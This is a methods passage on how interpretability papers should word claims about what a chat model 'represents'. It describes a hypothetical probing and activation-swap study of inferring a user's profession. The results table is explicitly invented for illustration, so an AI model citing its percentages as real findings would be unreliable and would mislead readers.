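Researchers disagree about what "represents" requires. Rather than claim that a chat model "represents that the user is a doctor", a paper would do better to use more specific verbs and report the evidence for each.

The researchers write 2,000 messages, half of them as if from doctors. No message states the user's profession, but each contains clues to it. The topic, the formality and the user's gender vary independently of profession. Each message also has a French translation and a twin that differs only in the clues to the profession. The researchers read activations at the last token of the message at layer 18, which they chose using 500 other messages, and they repeat everything with five random seeds. To test whether the model uses and reports the profession, they swap the component along the probe's direction between twins.

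If the swap had changed no answers, the paper could still use the word "encodes", but it would have to report the smallest effect its test could have detected. All figures in the table are invented.

| Claim | Estimand | Result | Comparison | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model *encodes* that the user is a doctor | Accuracy of a linear probe on unseen English messages | 91% (90–92% across seeds) | 64% for a probe on word counts, 66% for the same probe on an untrained network | Whether later layers use the information |
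| English and French messages *share* the direction | Accuracy of the English probe on French messages, without refitting | 85% | 90% for a probe trained on French, 51% for random directions | Whether the direction has the same effect in both languages |
| The model *uses* the direction when it answers medical questions | Share of twins for which the swap makes the answer more or less technical, as predicted | 38% | 3% for random directions, 61% for patching the whole activation, no change on unrelated questions | Whether other directions also carry the information, and whether the swap triggers an unnatural pathway |
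| The model *can report* that the user is a doctor | Share of doctors whom the model calls doctors when asked about their job, and share of these answers that the swap changes | 74%, of which the swap changes 52% | 6% of other users called doctors, 2% of answers changed by random directions | Whether the model would mention the profession without being asked |
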